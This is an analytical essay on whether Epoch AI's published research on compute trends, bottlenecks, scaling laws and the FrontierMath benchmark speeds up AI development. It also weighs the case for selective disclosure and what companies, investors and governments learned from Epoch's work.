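A warning like this speeds up AI if it is right, it reaches companies before they have worked it out themselves, and they can act on it. Early notice matters most for things that take years to build, such as power stations and chip factories, and hardly at all for things a company can buy within a month. A mistaken warning could slow AI down by directing money to an input that was never going to be scarce.

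This route doesn't depend on hype, because a company's planners would find research on power supply just as useful however dryly Epoch wrote about it. This harm is also the hardest to separate from the benefit to governments. Sevilla said that officials want to know which levers drive AI development, and an input that companies can't do without is one of those levers. Epoch can't choose who acts on its findings about such an input. If electricity is the tightest constraint, a government could slow AI down by restricting new power connections for data centres or speed it up by approving them faster, and a company could build its own power station.

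#### Supplying methods and targets

Developers can use some research directly. With a better scaling law, engineers can divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data in a way that produces a better model for the same money. A study of how to spread training across several sites may help them design the next system. Such research speeds up AI only if the method works on the very large models that matter most and at least one leading developer doesn't already have something as good.

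Claybrough's complaint about benchmarks is that they can give companies targets. When engineers improve a model, they try many changes and keep the ones that help, so they need a test that shows which ones do. Once every version of the model scores close to 100% on an old test, they need a new, harder one, such as FrontierMath, to tell the versions apart. The new test may also give companies a public score to compete over and a reason to work on whatever it measures.

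A benchmark has this effect only if it measures something that companies couldn't measure about as well with their own tests, and if the changes that raise the score also make the model better at other things. If engineers only teach the model to pass that one test, they don't advance AI in general.

Methods and targets can matter even if very few people notice them. Publicity has to move a great deal of money to advance AI by even a few weeks, but a useful technique can have an effect if just one capable team at a leading company reads the paper and adopts it. Critics who worry mainly about magazine headlines may be focusing on the less important part of Epoch's work.

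## The case for sharing some findings only with selected readers

If only part of Epoch's research helps companies build larger systems, Epoch could handle that part more carefully and publish the rest. It could show a sensitive finding to a few chosen readers, or publish a conclusion without the detail behind it. Epoch's original procedure allowed for both forms of selective disclosure.

### Epoch's procedure in 2022

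Sevilla described Epoch's procedure for deciding what to publish on 29 June 2022, in the discussion under Epoch's launch announcement. Epoch told its staff before publishing a paper or blog post, and any of them could object. The staff discussed the objection, and if they concluded that the piece would do more harm than good, Epoch did not publish it. If they couldn't agree, they asked some of Epoch's trusted partners for advice. Epoch shared some unpublished work privately and decided case by case who should get it.

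Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, asked how often staff had objected and what had come of it. On 1 July Sevilla recalled three in-depth conversations about particular pieces of work, none of which had led to a substantive change. He also recalled other cases, at least three in all, of projects being dropped or articles edited. He thought staff were good at noticing early when something might be controversial or could be presented less conspicuously.

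None of the discussions Sevilla remembered had stopped a publication. Epoch had held things back earlier, when staff were choosing projects and writing drafts. Perhaps the procedure was too lenient, or perhaps staff had already removed anything worrying before a colleague could object. Outsiders can't tell which, because there were only a handful of cases, all from one person's memory. Stein-Perlman had expected roughly this answer, and was surprised only that Sevilla had described a way of blocking finished work instead of editing it. Sevilla agreed that most discussions would probably end in edits.

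Sevilla gave a second reason for the downvote that he later withdrew. He thought it was bad policy to ask organisations whether they had secret projects, because an organisation that had one might have to lie.

His worry was reasonable. If an organisation denies withholding findings whenever it has none to hide, readers can take its silence as an admission. It can avoid this by never answering, but then readers can't tell whether its published work is a fair sample of what it found. If Epoch withheld every result that made scaling look easy, its public forecasts would underestimate the pace of progress, and the officials who relied on them wouldn't know.

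A month later, Conjecture, an AI alignment start-up, published a compromise in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). Under the policy, staff should not volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but if somebody asks directly, they should admit that they follow a policy of withholding some things and explain why.

Epoch's rule today is to publish by default. Neither the commitments on its website nor Sevilla's 2025 essay mentions staff objections, so it is unclear from these sources whether Epoch still uses the 2022 procedure. It could publish by default and still let its staff object.

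Epoch seems to weigh harm differently now. In 2022 it would not publish a piece whose harms outweighed its benefits. In the 2025 essay, Sevilla wrote that Epoch would continue with projects that advance AI as long as their main purpose was public understanding. A study meant mainly to inform the public, but whose harms outweighed its benefits, would pass the 2025 test and fail the 2022 one. The 2022 test applied to what Epoch published and the 2025 test to what it worked on, but this difference matters less if Epoch publishes nearly everything it takes on.

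### What Epoch could hold back

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) listed many ways true information can do harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a capable developer needs. For example, merely showing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that somebody else will build one. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something people could already have looked up.

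Few entries in Epoch's database are data hazards, since knowing how many operations it took to train GPT-3 is not enough to train a copy. In 2022, ofer's complaint about hype concerned an attention hazard. A chart can create this hazard even when the information was already available, because an investor could have read every paper behind the chart without noticing the trend.

Epoch can hold back in several ways. The most thorough is not to start a project, which rules out leaks but also leaves governments without the finding. Neutral framing, which means publishing the same numbers in less exciting language, sacrifices much less. At best it reduces hype, and only if journalists keep to the same tone.

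Delaying publication gives selected readers a head start and makes figures about frontier models less useful to rivals, since the training compute of the largest models can double in six months. But journalists and researchers would also get outdated figures.

Epoch could also publish conclusions without the data or methods behind them. Engineers would have no details to use, but an investor deciding whether to fund a data centre may need only the conclusion. A private briefing keeps the conclusion from investors too, as long as nobody who hears it passes it on.

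Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to hazardous information is to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, because the benefits of the information may be so much larger than the risks. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, since people who notice them may conclude that the idea is valuable.

### A proposal for using companies' data

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, proposed a form of selective disclosure specifically for Epoch in an exchange with the forum user deep. He made the proposal between late December 2024 and early April 2025, when Epoch was much larger than it had been in 2022.

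They were discussing what would happen if AI systems took over the research that improves AI. Better software could do more research, which would produce even better software. With a fixed stock of chips, progress might keep speeding up, or it might slow down as improvements became harder to find. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reduces the question to one number, the returns to research effort. If that number is above 1, growth keeps accelerating.

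deep estimated a version of this number from rough figures that Greenblatt had supplied:

ln(3.5) / (0.4 × ln(4) + 0.6 × ln(1.6)) × 0.6 ≈ 0.9

Here algorithmic progress grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, the computing power companies use for research by a factor of 4, and their researchers' effective labour by a factor of 1.6. The weights 0.4 and 0.6 are the relative contributions of compute and labour. Greenblatt based them on a guess that researchers would work about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute. The last 0.6 appears because only labour grows in this scenario.

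A result of 0.9 means that progress slows. If algorithmic progress were fourfold a year instead of 3.5-fold, the result would be 0.99, almost at the threshold. Greenblatt then suggested that a gain in efficiency probably increases AI labour by about the square of that gain. Under that assumption, the result doubles to 1.8 and progress keeps accelerating. The same rough figures can therefore lead to opposite forecasts, depending on this one assumption.

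Greenblatt thought Epoch's existing paper was pretty good, but he wanted an in-depth study of language models. He suggested that Epoch use public data and ask companies about their algorithmic improvements, staff numbers and compute for experiments, though he thought companies were somewhat unlikely to agree. Epoch might then publish only the final analysis "to reduce capabilities externalities".

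Better data is clearly needed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives estimates for language models and two other areas of AI. The estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and the available measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect.

Selective disclosure is at its most attractive here, because the public doesn't have the companies' data now. It would lose nothing and gain a better estimate. (Epoch's paying clients usually have the reverse arrangement, a private report and public data.)

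But the proposal would still release the conclusion, which may be more dangerous than the data it protects. If Epoch announced a result well above 1, backed by the companies' own figures, every AI company would have a new reason to automate its research before its rivals did. Even the data might not stay secret, because there are only a few frontier labs. If three of them took part and Epoch published an average, each could use its own figure to work out the average of the other two.

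### Software flaws and growth rates

Computer security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn the company that makes it before they publish the details. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explained why this tends to work. The company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers may also have found the flaw themselves, in which case publication helps them less.

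Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that the same conditions hold for their work. Defenders benefit from publication only if they can turn the knowledge into protection with reasonable effort and expense. A design for a uranium centrifuge, for example, helps a country make a bomb without helping its neighbour build a better bunker. Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits, such as recognising a colleague's voice on the telephone, which are much harder to change than code. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

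Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about deliberate misuse, whereas Epoch's critics worry about companies that don't intend harm. But the two suggested that the same reasoning could apply to people who use a technology carelessly or put other goals ahead of safety. In Epoch's case, that group would be companies hurrying to scale up, and the defenders would be officials and alignment researchers.

No one can fix a growth trend the way a company patches a software flaw. If training compute grows fourfold a year, no single company is responsible, so there is no obvious person to warn first. There is also no date after which publishing becomes safe. Governments can respond with rules, safety research or limits on chips, but these take years and need public support. If Epoch kept the trend private until society was ready for it, the secrecy would delay those preparations.

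A chart of rising compute rarely gives officials a specific problem to fix, but trend research might occasionally uncover one, much like a software flaw. Suppose Epoch discovered that companies were using a particular loophole to get round an export rule on chips. It would make sense for Epoch to tell officials first, so that they could close the loophole, and publish a month or two later.

Shevlane and Dafoe also argued that publication most helps people who can apply a finding but could not have discovered it themselves, a range of ability they called the "Goldilocks zone". The range depends on what researchers release. Code mostly helps less capable developers, while an original insight can help the best ones. Epoch could therefore release different parts of a study to different people. For a simple compute trend, the leading labs may be above the zone and most of the public below it.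 Smaller developers and large investors are more likely to be inside it, and Epoch can hardly keep a public chart from them.

Shevlane and Dafoe accepted that publishing a finding does less harm if the people who might misuse it would have discovered it anyway. But they rejected the excuse that another research group will soon publish the same thing, because every group could say that. They thought researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. By this standard, Epoch can defend publishing a finding by saying that AI companies already know it, but not by saying that another think tank would have published it.

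### Choosing readers and keeping secrets

Somebody has to decide who receives a private finding, and the more people receive it, the harder it is to keep private. Conjecture had a detailed system for both problems. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project. A private project was open to a looser group, such as the staff of another alignment organisation. The chief executive, as coordinator, had access to everything. Staff could make a private project public only if everyone working on it agreed and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approved.

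Conjecture kept its circles small because each additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, and their chances are independent, the chance that all of them do so is 0.95^30, or about 21%. If each has a 99% chance, it is about 74%. For a mailing list of 300 people who are each 99% reliable, the chance of no leak is only about 5%. Findings sent to most people working on AI safety would therefore be very unlikely to stay private.

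A headline number such as "fourfold a year" is especially hard to keep secret because it is short enough for anyone to repeat from memory, whereas most people would garble a training method. Other researchers may also be able to calculate the number from public papers, and a government may reveal it by acting on it. If officials choose a compute threshold and announce that it should last three years, readers can work out roughly what growth rate they assumed.

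Companies can sometimes keep a method secret for a surprisingly long time. In an undated note in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt described what he had heard from a credible source about o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's staff had reportedly believed that other leading companies already knew similar techniques, but those companies were substantially behind, so releasing o1 helped them more than OpenAI had expected. Greenblatt concluded that secrecy had worked surprisingly well despite much press coverage, and that AI companies' employees might be very bad at judging what other companies know. The account is secondhand and concerns a technical method, so it doesn't show that Epoch could have kept a growth rate secret, but it suggests that Epoch's staff could easily misjudge which findings the companies already have.

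Conjecture's policy covered only information that would directly help people build more capable AI, such as code for training networks faster. Some of Epoch's research on scaling laws might qualify, but a chart of past compute is quite different from the policy's examples. Conjecture was nevertheless wary of attention hazards. Its staff were not to reveal that they used a faster training method, even if it was already published, because this would draw attention to the method.

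A commenter on the policy thought that consulting outsiders could make a decision take months instead of days. The commenter also worried that the chief executive would have nobody to talk to about the whole picture, and suggested that two people should know every secret. Epoch's 2022 procedure was much lighter, but it also relied on advice from trusted partners in difficult cases. Sevilla did not name these partners. If they were mostly people in AI safety, the procedure would have given them a say over what everyone else could read.

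Bostrom noted that policies restricting information have often served special interests. Access can also go to whoever pays for the work. When Sevilla wrote about Epoch AI in June 2025, OpenAI was the only AI company with access to the FrontierMath benchmark, which it had commissioned. He acknowledged that this had "diminished confidence" in the results of OpenAI's models, and promised AI companies equal access to future benchmarks. That arrangement was commercial and not meant to prevent harm, but a private briefing for safety reasons could raise similar doubts if the chosen readers had a stake in the result.

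Selected readers can also change their minds about what to do with the information. Epoch's employees see its unpublished work, and some left to found Mechanize.

### Trusting a figure without its data

People who work on preventing pandemics already have to keep much of what they know secret. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post about effective altruists in that field, describes how hard it is to compare biological risks with risks from AI when even discussing a concrete threat could be dangerous. Advisers who can't explain their reasons also find it harder to be transparent and trustworthy with policymakers.

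Greenblatt's proposal would create a similar problem for Epoch. If it published only the number 1.8, readers would not know that half of it came from one assumption about labour. Some would believe it because they trusted Epoch, others would ignore it, and nobody outside Epoch could correct a mistake. Greenblatt's original estimate included its inputs and reasoning, which allowed deep to find an error in it. Greenblatt agreed with the correction.

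Epoch could reduce the problem by publishing its method and assumptions, keeping only the companies' figures private, and letting a few independent experts check those figures. Readers could then see which assumptions mattered most, although they would still have to trust the experts. This also wouldn't help if companies supplied misleading data.

### An argument for sharing more

Some people who take the risks of AI very seriously have argued for more openness. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that sharing what AI models can and can't do significantly reduces the risks, even if it also increases investment. He wrote the post at the request of ARC Evals, a team that tests whether models are capable enough to be dangerous.

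Christiano thought that developers who underestimate their models will take too few precautions, and that governments respond mainly to dangerous abilities they know about. People who build language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so outsiders learn the most from published tests. He also thought that the people most eager to scale up AI were already pushing so hard that extra enthusiasm would add little. He made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

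Christiano's argument resembles Sevilla's case for Epoch, but Christiano was more willing to estimate the benefit. He thought a realistic improvement in people's understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. He did not claim to have a complete argument, and the figure is hard to test because nobody can easily measure how well society understands AI.

ARC Evals was more cautious about publishing than Christiano was. On 1 August 2023 he added a note saying the team had just published some of its work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It had left out the transcripts and the details of the software that let the models act on their own. Policymakers could still learn from the results without other developers being able to copy the set-up. Christiano thought the team should eventually share considerably more.

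His argument supports publishing scores on FrontierMath and the Epoch Capabilities Index, since these describe what models can do. It gives less support to publishing a better scaling law, which could help engineers build the next model. One reader of his post similarly thought it was good to share test results but bad to share techniques for training models.

Much of Epoch's output falls between test results and training techniques. For example, a November 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which belongs to SpaceX. Huawei presumably knew its own capacity, but its American rivals may not have. Epoch could have given the estimate only to the American officials who decide on chip controls, but legislators and journalists would then have had to debate those controls without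 it.

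## Did AI companies and investors learn anything they did not already know?

Sevilla's claim that AI companies already know much of what Epoch publishes is hard to check directly, because companies rarely disclose what their staff knew and when. But many of them published a lot of research, especially before 2023, and comparing Epoch's work with those papers shows the minimum they must have known. Investors left no such record, so the main evidence of what they knew is what they paid for.

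### Records of past compute

Dario Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's 2018 estimate of how fast training compute was growing. By the time Epoch's founders published their own estimate in 2022, he had co-founded Anthropic and was its chief executive, so at least two frontier labs were already familiar with the trend.

The 2022 paper found that compute was growing more slowly than people thought. Over three years, compute would grow 1,500-fold at the rate OpenAI had estimated and 64-fold at Epoch's. Sevilla and colleagues thought many analyses based on the older figure were biased towards rapid developments. A planner at an AI company who believed them would have expected rivals' compute to grow more slowly, which would have given the company little reason to hurry.

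Epoch also measures past algorithmic progress. According to Epoch AI's *All articles*, better algorithms for language models have had the same effect as doubling compute every 5 to 14 months. People who train models can see this for themselves. Sevilla told Filan that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had just trained an equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-2 for about $700, and that Karpathy guessed the original had cost around $100,000 in 2019. The cost therefore fell about 2.7-fold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. A company that runs such comparisons on its own models all the time should know the rate better than Epoch does.

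Epoch's newer records of individual companies could tell a lab things it didn't already know about its rivals. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, along with data on companies' revenue, staff and compute. OpenAI's managers would certainly like to know how fast Anthropic is growing, but a company with a computing budget in the billions can easily pay a few analysts to read job advertisements and buy satellite images, which are available to anyone. A small fund or a start-up is much less likely to do this work itself, so it probably learns more from these records than the labs do.

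### Forecasts and studies of bottlenecks

Forecasts of compute were also public before Epoch existed. Ajeya Cotra, who now sits on Epoch's board, had estimated how much compute would be available in future years in a report on when transformative AI might arrive. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* replaced her estimate with a projection from 70 years of data. Any company could already have used the idea, but Epoch supplied better numbers.

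Companies that face a bottleneck usually know about it before anyone else. In October 2024 Sevilla described a shortage of machines for packaging chips, the step that joins a processor to its memory. He thought the shortage had kept Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC, from producing as many H100 chips as they could have sold. Each of the two has roughly 90% of its market, so they can't have needed Epoch to tell them about the shortage, but a fund manager deciding which suppliers to invest in might have.

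In its 2024 study, Epoch expected electricity to be the first limit on scaling. Amazon had bought a data centre site next to a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania some months earlier, so at least one large company was already looking for power. The study may still have helped companies that had thought less about it, or given their planners a better argument for spending the money.

A company can also have all the facts and still forecast badly. In the 2024 interview, Filan said that Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, had found that people who seriously try to forecast geopolitical events can do about as well as intelligence analysts with access to classified information, and perhaps better. Filan asked whether Epoch might likewise be better than AI companies at working out AI trends. Sevilla agreed "to some extent". He said that companies focus on the details and Epoch on the overall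 picture, although he would love to know more about the details.

A few minutes earlier, Sevilla had played down the risk of Epoch's work by saying that companies already knew much of it. Both answers can be true if companies know the separate facts and Epoch is better at putting them together. In that case, though, a company could learn from Epoch's forecasts even if it already knew every number in them.

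How much an AI company could learn from an outside forecast depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Tetlock's analysts predicted events that other people controlled, whereas AI companies partly decide how fast compute will grow. Their own budgets and chip orders are the best available forecast for the next year or two, and outsiders can't see most of them. Nobody has a budget for 2030 yet, so a careful outsider may forecast that year as well as anyone. This may be why Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030* from Epoch.

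### Methods that engineers could use

Replying to Claybrough's post in early 2025, Sevilla wrote that Epoch was willing, in service of its mission, to publish work that could "plausibly speed up AI development", and gave FrontierMath and a paper on distributed training as examples. The same question applies to Epoch's other technical studies, which he did not mention.

#### Improving a model after training

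One of these studies, which Epoch's researchers worked on with Open Philanthropy and the University of California, Berkeley in 2023, covered post-training enhancements. These are ways to improve a model after the compute-heavy part of its training, such as teaching it to use a calculator or prompting it to reason step by step. According to Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report*, several techniques improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 10 to 100 would. They typically require less than 10% of the original training compute, and often less than 1%.

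If a model cost $100 million to train, for instance, a $1 million technique might make it as good as one that cost $1 billion, and no company would ignore that. But the researchers had compiled existing techniques and measured them on a common scale, and AI companies had invented many of those techniques. OpenAI's researchers had shown in 2021 that a small model could match one 30 times larger on school maths problems if a second model picked out its best answer. Google's researchers had published step-by-step prompting in 2022. Epoch's comparison could have helped a developer choose between techniques, but the leading labs could also run it themselves, on better models.

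#### Spending more compute on answers

Another study, *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos, 2023), examined how far developers can substitute between training compute and inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model. For example, by having a model produce many answers and filtering out the bad ones, a developer could match a model trained with 10 times as much compute, while using about 32 times as much inference compute. Across all techniques, Epoch AI estimated that 10 to 1,000 times more inference compute could provide the same gain as 10 to 100 times more training compute.

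DeepMind had used the same approach in 2022 for AlphaCode, which wrote up to a million programs per problem and discarded most of them. Companies had also considered the opposite trade, training a small model for longer so that it costs less to run. Meta's researchers gave this as a reason for the design of their LLaMA models in early 2023, some months before the Epoch study.

Both trades later became central to the industry. Epoch's study came out fourteen months before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and in 2025 Epoch AI cited inference scaling as a trend it had investigated early. If the companies knew less about this than Epoch did, they may have learned something from the study.

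Epoch's study probably taught AI companies little about how to build a model like o1. It estimated what extra inference compute was worth, but OpenAI also had to train a model to use that compute well. If Greenblatt's secondhand account is right, OpenAI's competitors were substantially behind when o1 came out, even though the study had been public for more than a year. The study could have encouraged a lab to explore inference compute, but there is no public sign that it did.

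Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* is closer to business advice. It builds on the 2023 rule of thumb that each technique saves about an order of magnitude of compute, and concludes that labs should use similar amounts of compute for training and for running their models. Labs have their own sales forecasts and cost figures, so they could decide this split better than Epoch. Investors estimating future demand for chips might have found the paper more useful.

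#### Correcting the Chinchilla law

In 2022 DeepMind's researchers published a scaling law for balancing a model's size against its training data. They named it after Chinchilla, a model they had built to test it. The law has the form

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the model's error, N its number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants. The researchers estimated the best balance between N and D in three ways, one of which was to fit this formula to their experiments.

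In April 2024 Epoch's researchers reconstructed the experimental data from a chart in the DeepMind paper and refitted the formula. They found that DeepMind's published constants fit the data poorly and disagreed with the results of DeepMind's other two methods. The stated margins of error were also implausibly narrow. Margins that narrow would have required more than 600,000 experiments, and DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. The corrected constants imply that the best balance for a model of Chinchilla's size is about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 70 under the published ones.

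This corrected a widely used result, and anyone who had relied on the published constants could have used the correction to train a better model. DeepMind had little to gain, because it had already used the right balance for Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Meta's engineers fitted their own law for the largest Llama 3 model. They trained the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 90 times the number the corrected law gives for a model that size, because they wanted it to be cheap to run. The correction was most useful to academics and smaller developers, who couldn't afford to run hundreds of experiments.

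#### Training across many chips

The distributed-training paper that Sevilla mentioned was probably a November 2024 study of how data moves between chips. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging results. Epoch's researchers calculated that in a three-month run larger than about 10^28 FLOP, the chips would waste much of their time waiting. That was roughly a hundred times the largest run at the time, a size developers would reach in a little over three years if runs grew fourfold a year. The researchers added that developers might get past the limit by processing more data in each step, or by building models with fewer but wider layers.

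Claybrough had accused Epoch of showing companies which bottlenecks to work around, and this paper fits his description better than anything else Epoch had published. It describes a barrier that companies had not yet reached and suggests ways past it. Still, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had for years published methods for splitting models across chips, and Meta had described how it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 chips. A company's engineers would also notice the waiting time increase from one large run to the next. At most, the paper probably gave them an earlier warning and a cleaner way to calculate the limit.

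### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is the clearest case of Epoch giving an AI company something new, because the problems didn't exist until Epoch's mathematicians wrote them. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 advanced problems and owns them. It received the problems with their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it was to get only the questions. Epoch may test any company's model on the benchmark and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

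#### The late disclosure

Epoch announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to mention the company. Epoch requested permission before the announcement but received it only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported a score of about 25% on the benchmark. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper, but still did not say that OpenAI had access to the problems.

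In January 2025 a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement. Epoch had told the mathematicians not to discuss the problems by email, and they had signed confidentiality agreements. The post's author thought most of them believed that only Epoch would run the benchmark. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have insisted on being open with its contributors. He said OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. By 21 January, Fortune magazine had covered the criticism of OpenAI in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025).

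Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who was paying. Epoch later said that the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both can be true, since Epoch could have mentioned the sponsor without naming it. It told only some of the mathematicians that the sponsor was an AI company.

Besiroglu described the holdout set as a safeguard that let Epoch check models independently, but Epoch's lead mathematician said his team was still developing it. He personally believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

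#### What OpenAI gained

Much of the anger was about honesty, but some commenters also thought the arrangement would speed up AI. They worried more about OpenAI repeatedly testing its models on the problems than about it training on them. A company that has the problems and answers can check every small change against them. By contrast, one commenter wrote, "Evaluating the final model tells you where you got to." A company that must send Epoch a finished model gets back a single score, too late to guide most of its decisions.

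Another commenter asked whether OpenAI already had a vast supply of hard problems. It surely had plenty to train on, but research-level problems with answers a computer can check were much scarcer.

OpenAI's staff said they had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. This is plausible for o3, because OpenAI had the problems for only a few months before it presented the model, though it did have many of them by then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The denial does not cover later models. OpenAI later commissioned 50 harder problems, called Tier 4, and paid for an audit of the data in 2026. In June 2026, Epoch released a new version to address errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. OpenAI could have used even the flawed version to compare models, because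 a wrong answer in the key usually makes every model lose the same point.

OpenAI's later results don't settle whether FrontierMath helped the company. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the OpenAI model set a record of 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Help from FrontierMath could explain this pattern, but so could OpenAI putting more effort into mathematics.

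Without Epoch, OpenAI could have hired mathematicians itself or found another contractor. A commenter on the LessWrong post estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, and that Epoch expected to need its project leader for seven months. OpenAI could easily have afforded to pay for a benchmark like this. If Epoch had refused, OpenAI would probably have had a similar test within a year. Epoch can therefore have sped up only the part of OpenAI's progress in mathematics that depended on such a test, and by months rather than years.

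FrontierMath is also a poor example of the danger of publishing openly, because if the benchmark sped up OpenAI's research, it did so through private access that no other company had. According to the *FrontierMath* page for a newer benchmark of unsolved problems, Epoch AI now offers any company the programs that check solutions for a fee, and promises not to give anyone exclusive access. That is fairer to OpenAI's competitors, but it doesn't reduce the amount of help, since every company that buys the programs can test its models as often as it likes.

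### Who used the work and who paid for it

Epoch AI's staff had given talks at Anthropic by 2022. In 2023 Epoch AI listed Nvidia's blog and Google's announcement of its Bard chatbot among the places that had mentioned its research. Google would already have known how much computing power it was using, so it may have cited Epoch AI because readers find independent figures more convincing.

Several AI companies and investors have also paid Epoch. Epoch AI lists the following work for them, although it may leave out projects worth less than $30,000:

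| Client | Years | Work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024–2026 | FrontierMath, an audit of its data, and a program that checks solutions to unsolved problems |
| Google DeepMind | 2024–2026 | A joint report, model evaluations, and a test of its AI "co-mathematician" |
| xAI | 2025 | Model evaluations |
| Anthropic | 2024 | A small pilot for a new benchmark |
| Sequoia Capital Global Equities | 2025 | Research on trends in scaling reinforcement learning |
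| Bridgewater Associates AIA Labs | 2025–2026 | Consultations |

Google DeepMind also commissioned a study known as "Rosetta Stone", which Epoch and DeepMind researchers wrote together. Developers test different models on different benchmarks, so the scores are hard to compare. The study's method uses whatever scores exist to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told Epoch AI that the company was using this approach to understand its unreleased models, and that it supported "a wide variety of decision-making", though he did not say which decisions. DeepMind was also trying to extend the method to forecast dangerous capabilities, so some of its uses may make AI safer.

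Shah's statement is the best public evidence that a frontier lab has learned something useful from Epoch. It also contradicts any strong version of the claim that companies already know everything, since DeepMind would have had no reason to adopt a method it already had. But DeepMind helped develop the method, and might have developed it without Epoch.

Sequoia and Bridgewater, a hedge fund, presumably also thought Epoch could tell them something new. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* offers clients answers within 24 hours and market forecasts "to guide business decision-making". An investor managing billions of dollars can profit from a slightly better forecast even if it doesn't change how fast anyone builds AI.

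The companies and investors that paid for Epoch's work valued it, but they may have had reasons other than learning something new. xAI could have run a maths test itself, and may have wanted a result that outsiders would trust. A company may commission a report to save its staff time or to influence public debate. Sequoia and Bridgewater could have bought the same advice if Epoch had published nothing, so their contracts show that investors can learn from Epoch, but not how much they learn from its published research.

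### How a speed-up would show in the figures

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that training compute grows fourfold a year and that an Epoch report persuades the whole industry to bring its spending forward by one week. At any given date, compute would then be higher by a factor of

4^(1/52) ≈ 1.027

or about 2.7%. If the industry brought its spending forward by a month, the factor would be 4^(1/12) ≈ 1.12, an increase of about 12%.

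Even a week's speedup would take a lot of money. Anthropic spent nearly $40 billion on computing, at an annual rate, in the third quarter of 2026, and 2.7% of that is about $1 billion a year for one company. The effect would last only if companies stayed a week ahead of their old schedule. If they ordered some chips early and then bought fewer the following month, compute would soon return to its previous path.

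Nobody could detect a one-week shift in Epoch's own data. Even for entries labeled "Confident", Epoch allows for its compute estimates to be off by up to a factor of three, and compute takes about 41 weeks to grow that much. Averaging over many models reduces this error, but the growth rate is also uncertain. A one-month shift would be almost as hard to detect, because companies often delay or bring forward a model by that much for their own reasons.

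Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. A dated board paper or investment memo could show that managers had planned to wait, read an Epoch study, and then ordered chips or power earlier. An explanation from the people involved of what they would have done without the study would be even more convincing. For a technical method, good evidence would show that a lab adopted it from Epoch's paper and that it worked better than the lab's existing method. For FrontierMath, OpenAI's test records could show whether its researchers used the scores to choose between versions of a model.

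No company or investor appears to have published documents showing that it made a purchase or started a training run earlier because of Epoch. Companies have little reason to release such documents, so their absence doesn't show that Epoch had no effect. But critics have had several years to look for a case and have not publicly identified one. The evidence is equally consistent with Epoch having no effect and with it having sped things up by a few days or weeks.

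## What governments, researchers and the public gained from open data

The benefits of Epoch's research are nearly as hard to trace as the harm. An official who cites a chart might have made the same decision without it. Influence is clear only when there is evidence that the people who made a decision relied on Epoch's figures. The weakest evidence is praise that Epoch collects from its readers and selects for its own reports, since dissatisfied readers are unlikely to appear there.

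### The 10^26 threshold

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sevilla told Filan he suspected that officials drew on Epoch's data to set this threshold, but he was guessing. He imagined them noticing that no model had reached it yet, but that companies would plausibly try to within a year.

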